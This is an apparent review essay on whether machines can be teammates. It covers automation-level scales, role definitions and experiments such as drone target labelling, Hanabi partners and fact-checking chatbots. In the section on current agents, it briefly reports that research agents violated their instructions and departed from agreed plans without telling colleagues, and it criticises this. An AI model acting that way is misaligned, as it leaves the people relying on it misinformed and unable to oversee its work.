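A task is a piece of work that someone can finish, such as photographing a gully. A function is a kind of work that a person or machine does whenever it is needed, such as taking photographs. A role is a recognised position on a team, with responsibilities that outlast any single task. The scout on a rescue team, for example, is responsible for finding out what lies ahead and telling the others in time. That may include photographing the gully, noticing that nobody has looked at it, and choosing between the gully and the bridge when there is only enough battery for one. Unlike a camera, which performs a function and helps with tasks, the scout has to work out which tasks the role calls for.

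Two jobs can involve the same types of task but very different responsibilities. Hughes and Habli use a scheme from psychology with seven types of task, including managing, advising, negotiating and physical action. Under this scheme, scoring goals with an AI in a video game and flying an aircraft with one are both classified as physical action, solving problems that have a definite answer and solving problems that don't. One team member can also do several types of task, such as classifying an object and then advising whoever has to act on it.

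The same scheme distinguishes functional roles, which only one member has the expertise to fill, from divisional roles, which any member could fill. A surgeon and an anaesthetist have functional roles. Two rescuers who search different halves of a valley have divisional roles even if they never swap, because either could have searched the other half.

A machine's role can be functional or divisional. A drone and a rescuer mostly have functional roles, since the rescuer can't fly and the drone can't bandage an ankle. If the rescuer and an image classifier both look through the drone's pictures, their roles are divisional. The kind of role affects how reliable the machine has to be, because the rescuer can take over the classifier's share of the pictures if someone notices that it has failed, but nobody else can see into the gully if the drone fails.

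Swappable roles also have a drawback. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) had teams of three people control simulated robots of different kinds. The divisional teams, whose members had swappable roles, coped better with uncertainty about when tasks would arrive but performed worse overall than the functional teams. The divisional teams duplicated assignments, left robots underused and communicated infrequently. All the team members were human, so the experiment didn't test how well a machine would fill either kind of role. But it suggests that a machine able to do everyone's job could still make a team worse if nobody settles who does what.

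### Three places for a machine

In *Agent Roles in Human Teams*, Lewis, Sycara and Payne used simulations to examine Sycara and Lewis's three roles for a machine: helping one person, being a member of the team, and supporting the whole team.

In one simulation, three people identified contacts on a warship's radar. They had to decide whether each contact was a submarine, a surface ship or an aircraft, whether it was military or civilian, and whether it was hostile. Each decision belonged to a different station and depended on five readings, but each station showed only three, so the operators had to get the rest from each other. A software agent could help one operator by keeping track of the readings that operator had collected, or support the whole team by automatically sending readings to whoever needed them. Lewis and colleagues report that relaying and reminding seemed particularly effective.

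Supporting a team seems easier for software than being a member of one. To support a team by relaying readings, an agent needs to know who uses which reading. A member has to do its own job, understand its teammates' goals, see how their tasks depend on each other, and give the improvised help that people expect from a colleague.

Lewis and colleagues therefore tested reduced versions of a team member. In one experiment, a single radar operator worked with an agent that gave either a list of readings, a table that sorted them, or a verdict on the type of contact with an estimate of its certainty. Operators were most accurate with the verdict. They were also better at deciding whether a contact was military or civilian, although the agent didn't help with that decision, perhaps because they had more attention left for it. The researchers considered the agent that gave verdicts a teammate because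 it performed a whole decision task. One could equally call it an adviser, since the operator still had to act on the verdict.

A second simulation shows more clearly that a machine can be good at a task and less good for the team. Three commanders each planned a route to the same meeting point. They had 15 minutes to agree on routes that didn't overlap and on a suitable mix of vehicles. Some commanders had an autonomous agent that drew the shortest route by itself. Others had a cooperative agent that found the best route within a corridor the commander had drawn. A third group drew their own routes with an agent that only pointed out faults, such as impassable ground or too little fuel.

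Commanders with the autonomous or cooperative agent found shorter routes, met earlier and used less fuel than those whose agent only found faults. The autonomous and cooperative agents produced routes of very similar quality, but commanders with the cooperative agent were better at agreeing on vehicles and keeping their routes apart. Those with the autonomous agent had to steer it indirectly, by marking areas it should avoid, and often wished they could "just draw the route by hand". Lewis and colleagues believe this drew their attention away from the routes themselves and left them less prepared to discuss routes with each other.

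More recent agents support teams in more ambitious ways. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2025) studied AI advisers for teams of three people who had to find and dispose of bombs in a version of Minecraft. The advisers watched the team and sent text messages about how to work together better. They were working software, whereas many such studies have a hidden person play the AI. Team members could answer only by choosing from replies the adviser had prepared. Such an adviser resembles a coach, who has a role in the club but doesn't play.

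*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, sorts agents into two roles. Implementers help with a task, often for one person, and coordinators help several people communicate and work together. These roles correspond fairly well to the first and last places that Sycara and Lewis describe for agents. Their full member, which has its own share of the work and duties to the others, has no obvious counterpart in the review, although it is what the word "teammate" most readily suggests.

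### The ten-level scale

Most attempts to set a minimum for team membership use the scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the now standard version in 2000, and O'Neill and colleagues divide its ten levels into groups.

| Level | What the machine does | O'Neill and colleagues' group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Manual control |
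| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No autonomy |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No autonomy |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No autonomy |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Partial autonomy |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Partial autonomy |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | High autonomy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | High autonomy |
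| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | High autonomy |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | High autonomy |

They classify a machine at level 4 or below as automation. People who work with it may form a human-automation team but not a human-autonomy team. A machine at level 5 or above can be a team member if it also meets their other requirements. They used this threshold to choose the experiments for their review, so it has shaped what the field counts as evidence about teams.

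Their reason is that machines at levels 2 to 4 have no discretion and can't start anything useful without an instruction, whereas a machine at level 5 makes proposals to the team. One of their examples is RoboLeader, a program that monitors a simulated convoy and its search robots. It suggests route changes when something happens and makes them if its human teammate approves.

RoboLeader takes the initiative, but level 5 doesn't require it to. Level 5 differs from level 4 in that the machine can carry out its suggestion. A program that waits for someone to ask for a route, then drives it after approval, would be at level 5. One that warns of an ambush without being asked and suggests a detour, but can't steer, would be at level 4, although it shows more initiative.

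The level also depends on which task one rates. In the experiments with the synthetic teammate, the navigator planned the route but couldn't fly the drone. It would be at level 4 or lower if rated on its suggestions about flying, but it had considerable freedom in planning the route. Nobody doubted that it was part of the crew. The same problem arises with the radar agent that gave a verdict. If the decision belonged to the operator, the agent would be at level 4, and O'Neill and colleagues would count it as a tool, although Lewis and colleagues counted it as a teammate.

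At the other end of the scale, a level 10 machine has all the autonomy that O'Neill and colleagues require but ignores the people it works with. Only their separate requirement of interdependence would exclude it from the team. O'Neill also seems to have had doubts about the autonomy threshold, since he calls in his slides for more work on whether it is enough to separate a teammate from a tool.

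### Four ways to label a target

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of what changes when a machine can hold a role, because its experiment included conditions with and without that ability. Participants worked with four simulated drones that looked for soldiers along several desert routes. They had to label the soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral and then choose the route without enemies for a convoy. Each participant flew four five-minute missions, one in each condition, in varying order. The analysis covers 41 of the 49 participants because the researchers excluded two for limited English and six for extreme scores on trust or distrust.

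In the manual condition, the drones photographed possible targets and the person labelled them. In the advice condition, a message suggested a label, but the person still had to select one from a menu. In the consent condition, the drone had already selected the label in the menu, and the person confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone labelled and confirmed the target by itself, and the person could change the label afterwards. Rebensky and colleagues put this condition at level 7 because the drone acted first and informed the person afterwards, although the name "veto" may suggest level 6.

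| Average result | Manual (level 1) | Advice (level 4) | Consent (level 5) | Veto (level 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose the wrong route | 4 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 41 | 2 of 41 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

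Accuracy, stress and workload were all significantly better under consent and veto than under manual and advice, with no significant differences within either pair. O'Neill and colleagues draw their line between these two pairs, so at first sight the results support it well.

But the drones were equally competent in the advice, consent and veto conditions, labelling about 92 per cent of targets correctly in each. The only change from advice to consent was that the menu already contained the drone's answer. One participant said of the advice condition that "it still feels like manual", because the picture still needed checking. The improvement therefore seems to come from saving people a step. Ratings of how well the team coordinated varied little, from 3.21 to 3.38 on a four-point scale, whereas one would expect a larger change if a tool had become a teammate.

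As the drones' autonomy rose, more people failed to correct wrong labels, with the most failures in the veto condition. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that people became complacent, and recommend leaving detection to the drones but requiring human consent for identification. Two people chose the wrong route in the veto condition and none did in the advice condition, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

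Even the manual condition fits the scale awkwardly. At level 1 the machine offers no help, yet these drones flew themselves, avoided collisions and found most of the targets. The rating of 1 applies only to the labelling decision. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for this by giving separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can then have several levels, and it is unclear which must reach 5 for the machine to be a teammate.

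### Autonomy that changes with the situation

In all four of Rebensky's conditions, the drones stayed at one level of autonomy for the whole mission. Human colleagues rarely work like that: the same person may answer the phone without asking anyone but check before signing a contract.

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) tested whether a machine does better if it also varies how much it decides alone. In a computer game, 50 people each worked with a robot across an office counter. They earned 5 points for each book shelved or folder completed and 1 point for each piece of trash thrown away. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up their labels, so neither could finish a folder alone. Either could answer the doorbell to accept a new box, but the person had a limited field of view and could miss that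 it was ringing.

The robot had four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, it followed the person's commands. At the low level, the person still controlled it, but it could ask for instructions when it determined that it should switch to another action. The partial and high levels left more to the robot. It could ask the person to choose its next action, propose one and ask for confirmation, or switch by itself and tell the person. One version of the robot moved between levels according to rules about the situation. For this, the researchers gave the robot an estimate of what the person could see.

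Teams scored highest with the robot that changed its level, and people also rated it the most intelligent. A fixed level would do worse in this game because a robot that has to ask before answering a doorbell may lose the delivery, while one that never asks may start on the work the person was about to do. The researchers wrote the robot's rules for this game, drawing on earlier work and a pilot study, so the result is weaker evidence that a machine could work out such rules in an unfamiliar office.

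The wider evidence is mixed, which fits both experiments. Among the studies in O'Neill's review, more autonomy tended to improve results. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* finds that more autonomy is neither always helpful nor always harmful. The effect depends largely on how people and machines share control, how smoothly they hand over responsibility, and whether the people still know what is going on. If the best level of autonomy changes from minute to minute, a minimum level is an odd requirement for team membership. For example, the office robot would qualify when it answered the door but not when it asked which folder to file.

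### What the scale measures

Some researchers want to abandon such scales. In a reply to David Kaber's partial defence of the scales, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels of automation predict much about how people perform in complex work, or that the existing data can support design decisions there. If they are right, it would be surprising if we could use the same levels to tell who is on a team.

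A common criticism of the scale, and part of the case for coactive design, is that it treats autonomy as a property of the machine alone and ignores the relationship in which the work happens. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz read the scale in almost the opposite way. They argue that it assumes the machine is capable and describes a relationship in terms of who may start an action, stop it or intervene.

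The two readings are less opposed than they look, because the scale does describe a relationship, but only the part that concerns authority. A drone at level 5 needs its operator's approval before it acts. The level doesn't specify how well the drone does its job, whether the operator can see the drone's sensor data, whether the drone can detect that the operator is busy, or how either responds to the other's mistakes.

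Goodrich and colleagues propose a separate measure for that last point. A machine's behaviour potential is the set of all the courses of events that its program could bring about within a time limit, from every possible starting situation. Its success potential is the part of that set that reaches the goal. They then define

fulfilment = size of success potential ÷ size of behaviour potential

If each of 100 possible starting situations leads to one course of events, and a drone would complete its search from 80 of them, its fulfilment is 0.8. The other 20 indicate how often it would need help. Fulfilment depends on the machine's surroundings as well as its program. In a simulated grid, a robot that moved in its intended direction only 40 per cent of the time learned to stay near its starting area, because it was too likely to hit a wall in the narrow passages to the goal.

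Independence from help is a poor guide to whether a machine could hold a role. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool can score a perfect 1, given a strong enough air conditioner and enough time, because it never needs help, yet it can do almost nothing. A doctor who often asks colleagues for advice would score lower, even though knowing when to ask is part of the doctor's skill. Johnson and Vera call this kind of competence "teaming intelligence", meaning the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. It includes sharing information and requesting help as well as doing one's own part.

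### Grading the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent's autonomy by the user's role. From lowest to highest autonomy, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as the designer's choice. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a limited agent can have a lot if its job is simple.

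In one example, the agent, its software tools and the request stay the same while the user's role changes. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report. As a collaborator, the user edits a plan the agent has drafted, and they divide the work. The user might analyse the data while the agent reads reports, and can take over the agent's part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work but asks about the user's preferences and for direction. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take over or edit the results directly. An approver signs off on what the agent brings them, and an observer mostly watches.

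This scale has an advantage over the older one for studying teams. The most team-like arrangement is at the second-lowest level, where Feng and colleagues say communication is richest and most frequent. At higher levels, the agent does more and the user takes part less. A minimum level of autonomy can't capture this decline in participation, because an agent can exceed the minimum and reach a level where it and the user barely work together.

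The alternative considers only the agent's relationship to whoever made the request, but a teammate also has duties to others. The drone's operator could be an approver while the rescuers on the ground, who never asked the drone for anything, depend on it for warnings. A single level can also hide differences within a job, much as "manual" did for Rebensky's drones. The user might collaborate on the analysis but only observe the search for reports.

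### Competence, permission and initiative

Much of the confusion about autonomy comes from treating three requirements as one. Competence is being able to do the work. Permission is being allowed to decide and act without asking each time. Initiative is starting useful work, or raising a problem, without waiting for a request. A machine can have any two of these without the third, as in these invented cases.

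| What the drone lacks | What happens |
|---|---|
| Competence | It may choose where to search and does so unprompted, but it keeps reporting deer as hikers |
| Permission | It spots floodwater in a gully and proposes a warning, but only the operator may contact the crew |
| Initiative | It can recognise floodwater and may contact the crew, but it says nothing until someone asks |

Several well-known definitions blur the distinctions between competence, permission and initiative. Lyons and colleagues' "agency" combines the capability to act with the authority to do so. Goodrich and colleagues describe an account by Jeffrey Bradshaw and others that separates self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, from self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. This distinguishes competence from permission but leaves out initiative, since a machine free from outside control may still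 do nothing until it receives a request. O'Neill and colleagues try to identify initiative using a scale of permission. But even at Feng's lowest level, where the agent may not act without approval, it can offer suggestions that nobody requested.

Of the three, permission is the easiest for people to change, because designers and employers can grant or withdraw it without altering the machine. In one study cited in the 2024 evaluation of the office robot, people could choose how much freedom to give software that switched their electricity tariff. Half raised it to semi-autonomous, half left it at the lowest setting, and nobody chose full autonomy. In another study cited there, people interviewed about responding to cyberattacks preferred more autonomy for the AI when the risk was low and more control for themselves when it was high. If permission decided whether a machine was a teammate,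 the same software would be a teammate for some customers and a tool for others.

A role requires some permission to act without asking, though not much, since a member who has to ask before every action is hardly responsible for anything. Goodrich and colleagues mention that research on nurse practitioners also uses levels of autonomy, and a nurse who needs a doctor's signature for some prescriptions still has a role on the ward. The National Academies committee says that teammates carry out their roles with some independence, and it treats autonomy as a state that can change during the work rather than another word for AI.

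How much initiative a machine needs depends on the role. A script was enough for the expert pilot in the synthetic teammate experiment, so a machine in a routine role might need only to do its regular duties unprompted and report when it can't. A scout needs more initiative, because nobody can list in advance everything it should notice. This suggests a lower threshold than level 5. The machine must be competent enough for others to rely on its part, have permission to make at least the routine decisions in that part, and take enough initiative that nobody has to request each step. Whether it can also answer for its mistakes is a separate question.

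### Do current agents hold roles?

For agents that write software, competence at the task is no longer the obvious obstacle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, which tests AI on long tasks, that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. On a benchmark for reproducing the results of published research, AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later.

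Permission is more limited in practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Many human contractors divide decisions with their clients in much the same way, so this division doesn't prevent Claude from having a role.

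How long the arrangement lasts may matter more. Hughes and Habli observe that teams usually last for more than one interaction, which is one way they differ from tool use. An agent that fixes a program and stops when the session ends has completed a task, even if it took 16 hours. An agent built on the same model would have something much closer to a role if it looked after the program for a year, checking for failures each morning and repairing them within agreed limits.

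Research is a harder test, because researchers are supposed to decide what is worth doing. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Supervised work can still be a role, since most employees have supervisors, and leading work implies more than carrying out instructions. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't show who decided that the work was worth doing.

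An earlier Anthropic experiment focused more specifically on judgement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. This is fairly direct evidence that Claude is getting better at a decision researchers make all day. It can't be evidence of initiative, because the experimenters chose the points and asked for a next step, whereas a colleague would also have to recognise when the work had reached such a point.

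An agent can do the steps of a job well and still not be able to fill the role. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers, so that they couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the papers' original authors reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers may have been hard on rival answers to their own questions, but they also knew the subject well enough to spot a weak argument. An agent like this could fill the role of engineer on a research team but fail in the role of researcher.

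The logs also showed agents violating their instructions. This is different from useful initiative in a role, which includes telling the others about a change of plan. If an agent departs from the agreed plan without telling its colleagues, they go on relying on work that it isn't doing, so the departure makes it a worse teammate even when its own idea is reasonable.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let a coding agent choose even its own research questions. Working from an instruction document, with no research input from people, the agent produced five finished papers. AI reviewers rated them as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had checked these reviewers against human decisions. The one or two sentences that set the research area also affected the kind of research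 the agent produced.

The agent can evidently form a question and pursue it to the end, which takes more initiative than answering one. But it was following instructions when it chose the question. A researcher on a team sometimes has to point out, without being asked, that the whole group is working on the wrong question.

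## Is a machine a teammate if people feel that it is one?

A programmer who works with a coding agent every day may feel that they are a team, even if the agent would never point out that the whole group is working on the wrong question. Some researchers think this feeling is part of what makes them a team. Lyons and colleagues argue that because machines are deterministic and follow algorithms, the distinction between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". A pilot who finds a drone harder to predict than an autopilot may have to think about what the drone is trying to do, and then begins to treat it as a partner.

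If perception decides whether a person and a machine are a team, one can find out by asking the person. O'Neill's definition relies partly on perception, since it requires people to recognise the machine as a member. But it is not obvious what leads people to see a machine as a teammate. Rix, in *From Tools to Teammates*, observes that researchers describe the prerequisites for this perception inconsistently and often ignore what psychologists have learned about human teams.

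### The blue team

Psychologists know at least two ways to make people feel part of a human team. One is to give them a shared identity, such as a team name. Another is outcome interdependence, which ties each person's result to how the whole team does. Nass, Fogg and Moon tested whether either would work with a computer as the partner in *Can computers be teammates?* (1996).

Fifty-six undergraduates each read about a survival situation in the desert and ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a compass, by importance for staying alive. Each student then exchanged opinions with a computer about every item and ranked them all again.

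The experimenters told some students that they belonged to the "blue team" and that their teammate was the "blue computer". They told the others that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told some students that they would get the same evaluation as the computer, and others that they would be evaluated only on their own work. Each student therefore had one of four combinations of label and evaluation.

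The computer gave every student the same information about the items. Its ranking came from applying a fixed rule to the student's ranking, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement. For example, an item the student ranked second came fifth on the computer's list.

Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like a team with it, based on their answers to five questions, such as whether they saw it as a partner. They also considered it more similar to themselves, rated its information as better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its ranking. The team name had no significant effect on any of these. For team feeling, the F-value was 12.46 for the shared evaluation and 0.88 for the name. An F-value compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, and chance alone gives a value of about 1.

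The results are a little less varied than they look, because two of the questions count towards the scores for both cooperation and openness to influence. The change in rankings is better evidence because it measures what students did. Even so, a student who is evaluated jointly with a partner might move closer to the partner's opinion out of prudence, without feeling part of a team.

Nass and colleagues doubt that the name failed because the sample was too small. They suggest that a label may work only if it makes people feel they depend on each other. Group membership does seem to matter in some settings. Lyons and colleagues cite research in which people preferred robots in their own group to humans outside it.

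A more serious weakness is that nobody in the experiment worked with a human partner. Nass and colleagues conclude that being on a team with a computer has the same effects as being on one with a person, but they rely on earlier studies of people for the comparison. When Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared the two more directly, participants gave more social signals to an interviewer they were told was human than to one they were told was a computer. Musick and colleagues (2021), in *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?*, studied 46 all-human teams but led some to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. In interviews afterwards, the teams that believed this described their teamwork differently from the others.

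The desert experiment also raises a problem for defining a team by how people feel. The experimenters strengthened the feeling of being a team just by telling students about the evaluation, without changing the work. Nass and colleagues recommend this approach to designers, who could emphasise a user's dependence on the computer and leave the interaction as it is. But if feeling like a team were enough, the same exchange of messages could become teamwork because of one sentence about marking. The students who felt more like a team also gave more weight to a ranking that was not based on any knowledge of the desert.

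### Six signs of a teammate

Wynne and Lyons developed a more detailed account of what people perceive. They define teammate-likeness as the extent to which someone sees an autonomous machine as a teammate rather than just a tool. It has six dimensions, illustrated here with invented remarks a rescuer might make about a drone.

| Dimension | What the person perceives | A rescuer's remark |
|---|---|---|
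| Agency | The machine can decide and act for itself | "It chose the east slope without asking me" |
| Benevolence | It means well | "It was looking out for me" |
| Interdependence | Each needs the other's work | "I couldn't have searched the gully without it" |
| Rich communication | It conveys more than bare data | "I could tell it was in trouble" |
| Synchrony | Both have the same picture of the task | "It knew where I was going next" |
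| Team focus | It builds a relationship beyond the task | "It always greets me in the morning" |

Some of these perceptions can simply be wrong. If an operator at base chose the east slope, the rescuer is mistaken about the drone's agency, even if the remark was sincere. It is harder to say what would make the remark about benevolence true, since the drone may have followed a rule about staying near people.

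Lyons and colleagues think agency may be the clearest difference between autonomy and automation. They cite a survey in which most people thought autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that break certain rules of engagement. This is weak support, because people might want a weapon to refuse such orders for the same reason they want a gun to have a safety catch.

A follow-up survey asked workers about technologies they considered intelligent. About a third said the technology was a teammate rather than a tool. The researchers asked these people why, and asked the rest what would change their minds. Four coders sorted the answers into themes. All six dimensions were prominent, and so was "humanness", although it was unclear whether people meant something separate by this or were describing the six dimensions in another way.

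A third is a surprisingly large share, but it reflects how people use the word "teammate" more than what their machines are like. The workers themselves decided which technologies were intelligent, and nobody checked whether a machine had its own role in the work or responded to what its user did. A larger survey has the same limitation. Blaha and Morris, in *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, report that more than 1,100 users of smart technology expected a good teammate to be reliable, competent and communicative, to build human-like relationships, and to help when someone has too much to do. They also warn about the gap between what people think the technology can do and what it can actually do.

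Researchers later turned the six dimensions into questionnaires and tested the questionnaires with written stories about technologies that were high or low on each dimension. Readers gave higher ratings on a dimension when the story described the technology as high on it. Interdependence, rich communication and team focus were separately related to how committed readers felt to the technology. The questionnaires can therefore detect these qualities when a writer has made them obvious, which is easier than detecting them at work.

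The ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as...*, people judged an AI from simulated conversations. They rated it more like a teammate as they saw more of it, and their ratings varied with their attitudes to robots and their general readiness to trust. Two people could therefore watch the same AI do the same things and disagree about whether it was a teammate, and both would be right if the answer depended only on how each person felt.

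### Three partners at cards

A better test would keep the task the same and change only the partner. Attig and colleagues did this with the card game Hanabi, in the largest effort among these studies to measure how cooperation with a machine feels. They developed two questionnaires and tested them in three studies with 409 people in total. People rate each statement in the questionnaires from 1, "completely disagree", to 6, "completely agree".

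The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how well a partner seems to cooperate on a single task. Its 14 statements come from an account of good partners by Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson, and they overlap heavily with coactive design. For example, people rate whether the agent was dependable, whether they could influence how it proceeded, and whether it used information they shared. Attig and colleagues dropped a fifteenth statement, about whether the agent realised that it and the person had different approaches, because it worked badly.

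The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the person feels part of a team. Three of its nine statements are about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three are about the person's own contribution ("I supported the agent"), and three are about the partner's contribution. Attig and colleagues expect this feeling to build up as partners work together repeatedly, though they think one demanding task can be enough.

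In the first study, 94 students each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a learned one. Players can't see their own cards, so they depend on their partner's hints. The rule-based program used a strategy that came from human play, while the learned program had developed its own by playing with the rule-based one. Students found out whether each partner was human only after their two games together, just before filling in the questionnaires.

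| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based program | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Feeling of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Students rated the human as slightly more cooperative than the rule-based program, and both as far more cooperative than the learned one. Overall teaming scores for the human and the rule-based program did not differ statistically significantly. Students felt almost as much like a team with the rule-based program as with the human, even though they knew by then which partner was the machine.

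The students' ratings of their own contribution hardly changed. With the learned program, students who thought less of their partner's competence even tended to rate their own contribution higher. Attig and colleagues suggest that people like to think of themselves as cooperative whoever they work with, and that players can hardly avoid cooperating in Hanabi. These high ratings raise the learned program's overall teaming score to 3.3, so the 2.8 for the feeling of being a team is more informative.

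All three partnerships had the same rules, shared score and permitted hints. If those features alone make a team, the students were on a team with all three partners, yet their feelings differed by almost two points. One could conclude that a team needs something more, which only two of the partners provided.

But the students may have noticed only that the learned program was a bad partner. Programs trained with a single partner often play well with that partner but make more mistakes with others. Across the samples in the first two studies, the feeling of being a team had an average correlation of 0.66 with the partner's perceived competence and 0.56 with its perceived warmth. Yet a human player who misread every hint would still be on the team. Attig and colleagues recommend that future studies compare the ratings with performance and with behaviour, such as whether people say "we" when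 they describe the work.

The results also fit poorly with the idea that people see a machine as a partner when they can't predict it. The learned program had developed its own way of playing, while the rule-based one followed rules that came from people. On most accounts of autonomy, there is at least as much reason to call the learned program more than automation. Yet students felt much more like a team with the rule-based one, probably because they could understand what it was doing.

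Players didn't have enough information to judge some of the statements. They were unusually unsure about "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me", which makes sense because the game was designed to give both players the same goal. That statement is also the closest to joint commitment, so the scale may be least reliable where philosophers' requirements are strictest.

### A helpful chatbot and a route planner

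When one partner does something the other didn't ask for, the two can have different goals. In the second study, 182 people checked short encyclopedia articles for factual errors with four versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4o Mini. Each person did three tasks with each version.

- The Focused version helped correct the errors and did nothing more.
- The Augmented version also gave sources for its corrections, without being asked.
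- The Conflicted version helped with the errors but also simplified the text, which the user did not want.
- The Failed version did not help with the factual errors, though it implied that it could correct spelling.

According to Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Is it me or is it us*, theorists expect people to feel more like a team with an agent that has more autonomy. Attig, Winzer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding successful human–AI teaming*, report that people preferred the Augmented chatbot, which went beyond their instructions in a way that served their goal, to the one that kept strictly to instructions and to those that worked against the goal or failed to meet it. The Conflicted chatbot also acted on its own initiative, but people liked it less than the Augmented one. Autonomy improved people's opinion of a chatbot only as long as it did not undermine what they wanted.

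This is sensible, but the study gives another reason to distinguish cooperating well from being on a team. A human editor who insists on simplifying an article can be tiresome to work with and still be a colleague. The fact-checking task is also a doubtful example of teamwork, since a user could in principle finish it with one request and one answer.

The third study looked at Tesla's trip planner, which uses current data to recommend routes and charging stops. Attig and colleagues did not expect anyone to see it as a teammate. They surveyed 133 electric car drivers who used the planner, recruiting them at Tesla charging stations in northern Germany and in an online forum. The drivers' answers on the cooperativity scale were consistent enough for the scale to seem usable with such a tool.

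But Attig and colleagues did not give them the teaming scale. They argue that people can feel part of a team only with something they perceive as having at least a little agency, meaning that it pursues goals, makes decisions and contributes actively rather than just producing outputs. The planner has no obvious agency, so they thought it did not meet this condition.

They may well be right about the planner, but their argument depends on how the planner seems to drivers, and they did not ask drivers whether it seemed to have goals. A driver it had guided across Germany with 5 per cent of the battery left might have agreed with the statement "The agent and I were a team". Low scores on that statement would have supported the idea that perceived agency is a prerequisite, and high scores would have shown that people can feel part of a team without it.

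The decision also suggests that even researchers who study the feeling that a machine is a teammate do not define a team by it. They first judged whether the planner could be a teammate, without relying on how drivers felt. If drivers had given it a 5, Attig and colleagues would presumably have doubted the scores before accepting the planner as a teammate.

### The seal and the factory robot

Paro, the robot seal, is a good test of whether feeling like a team is enough to make one. Suppose a resident of a care home strokes Paro every evening, talks to it and says that the two of them are a team. The affection is real and may do the resident a lot of good. But they have no shared task, and neither has to plan around what the other will do. If the resident leaves Paro on a chair for a week, no joint work is delayed.

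Someone who thinks that perception is enough could reply that the resident may love Paro without believing that they are working together. This is a fair reply, and a good questionnaire should distinguish affection from the belief that one is working with the machine.

People can also be wrong about working together, so feeling like a team is not sufficient. For example, a drone whose receiver has failed might be flying a route someone programmed that morning, which by chance follows a rescuer up the north valley. The rescuer waves, the drone happens to turn, and the rescuer feels that they are searching as a team. When the rescuer crosses to the south valley and counts on the drone to follow, it continues north. The feeling was sincere and was about joint work, not affection, but the drone had never responded to anything the rescuer did.

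To test whether the feeling is necessary, imagine a worker and a robot that exchange parts in a manufacturing cell. The robot slows down when the worker falls behind and moves on to another part when one doesn't fit, and the worker changes the order of the work to suit the robot. Suppose the worker regards the robot as equipment and would never call it a teammate.

A person does not seem to need to feel attached to a machine for the two to be a team. If attachment were necessary, a worker and a robot could become a team just because the worker grew fond of the robot over a summer, even if they handled every part exactly as before. People on human teams can also feel little attachment to each other, and psychologists say that such teams have low cohesion, not that they have stopped being teams.

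The worker does need some beliefs about the robot. Someone who didn't know that it slowed down for people might rush to keep up, or stop the line whenever a part stuck. But knowing what the robot can do and relying on it is different from feeling that it is a partner. O'Neill's requirement that people recognise the machine as a member is probably most useful if recognition means knowing that the robot has a role in the work and taking that role into account. The worker recognises the robot in this sense. The stricter idea of joint commitment would also require the worker to believe that the robot shared the goal, and a worker who sees it as equipment might not believe that.

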